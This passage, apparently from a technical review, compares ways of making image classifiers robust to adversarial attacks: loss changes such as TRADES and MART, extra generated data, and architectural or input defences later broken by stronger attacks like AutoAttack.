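One-step training kept 84% of the robust accuracy for about a fortieth of the computation. The gap can be narrower on smaller networks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, on an 18-layer network, robust accuracy was 43.48% with a one-step method called ZeroGrad and 46.95% with ten-step training. For a developer with little computing power, the choice of attack in training therefore matters far more than the choice between plain adversarial training and TRADES.

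### Reasons to prefer a change of loss

A new loss leaves the finished network as fast and as small as before. This is a clear advantage over using a larger network, which needs more computation for every picture, and over cleaning each input with a diffusion model. Extra data has the same advantage, and it can even reduce the computation needed to run a network. Bartoldson's law predicts that a network half the ideal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation if it learns from more pictures.

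TRADES is also easy to adopt. It adds only a few lines to an existing training program and requires no new images or licence checks. This matters most where related data is scarce, as the Tiny ImageNet results suggest.

Some developers also can't change the network. The chip in a camera may support only certain layers, or a company may have tested and approved one architecture for a product. New weights fit into such a system without further engineering, as they do when developers fine-tune a finished language model. But a fixed image classifier gains more from data than from the loss. Gowal's 28-layer network rose from 50.80% to 51.91% with TRADES, while Wang's network of the same size reached 67.31% with TRADES and 20 million generated images.

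A change of loss can be combined with almost any other change. TRADES added about one point both with and without extra photographs, so the gains from the loss and the extra data hardly overlapped. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model in the training objective as well as for generating images. It adds a training signal that aligns the classifier's internal representations with the diffusion model's, and reports consistent improvements to adversarial training.

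### Reasons to look elsewhere

The most serious objection to losses computed only on clean images is that, unless they include a gradient or a provable bound, nothing in them limits what the network does a short distance away from those images. Temperature scaling, logit squeezing, label smoothing and the centre losses all looked robust at first, but their accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell close to zero under strong attacks.

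Changing the loss also makes gradient masking more likely, because standard attacks follow the gradient of a loss. Adversarial training reduces this risk but does not remove it. Gowal and colleagues trained a 70-layer network with MART and extra images, and its accuracy was 71.08% under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under their stronger attacks. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have overstated the benefit of the loss by about ten points.

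The main objection to losses for adversarial training is that their gains are small. Gowal and Pang found that TRADES adds one to two points to a well-tuned baseline, and Al-Najjar's comparison shows a gain of three at most. Later losses differ by even less. Kanai's SOVR, for example, beat TRADES by 0.2 points on the larger network, about as much as results vary by chance between training runs. Researchers have also tried many losses on the same 10,000 test images, so a few will look slightly better by luck.

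The first of these objections is a good reason to reject a clean-picture loss as a defence, however well it scores under PGD. The last only affects priorities, because a gain of one point for 9% more computation is still worth having. A developer should tune the weight decay and look for more data before trying a newer loss.

### Failed defences that left the loss alone

Defences that change the architecture or the input have failed in much the same way. Xiao's network uses an activation called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest signals in each layer. Its published accuracy under attack was 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%.

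ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, deletes random pixels from the input image and reconstructs it from the rest, in the hope that an attacker's carefully arranged changes won't survive. Croce and Hein reduced its accuracy from 52.8% to 26.3%. Both defences ended up well below the 44.04% of Mądry's adversarially trained network. Most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 were also of these kinds.

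Cleaning inputs with a diffusion model has looked better under AutoAttack, but Wang and colleagues note that its success depends on randomness in the cleaning. They cite later work in which attacks on the intermediate steps, or adversarial examples built on other networks, may defeat it. MeanSparse's 1.6-point gain over Bartoldson's network is also less certain than that network's original 73.71%, because MeanSparse, like k-winners-take-all, cuts signals off at a threshold.

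The architectural changes with a better record are larger networks and smooth activations, which make adversarial training work better but are not defences on their own. SortNet is an exception, since its design allows a proof of robustness. The successful methods all take altered pictures into account in their training or design. By contrast, random pixel deletion, k-winners-take-all and most losses on clean pictures only make such pictures harder to find.
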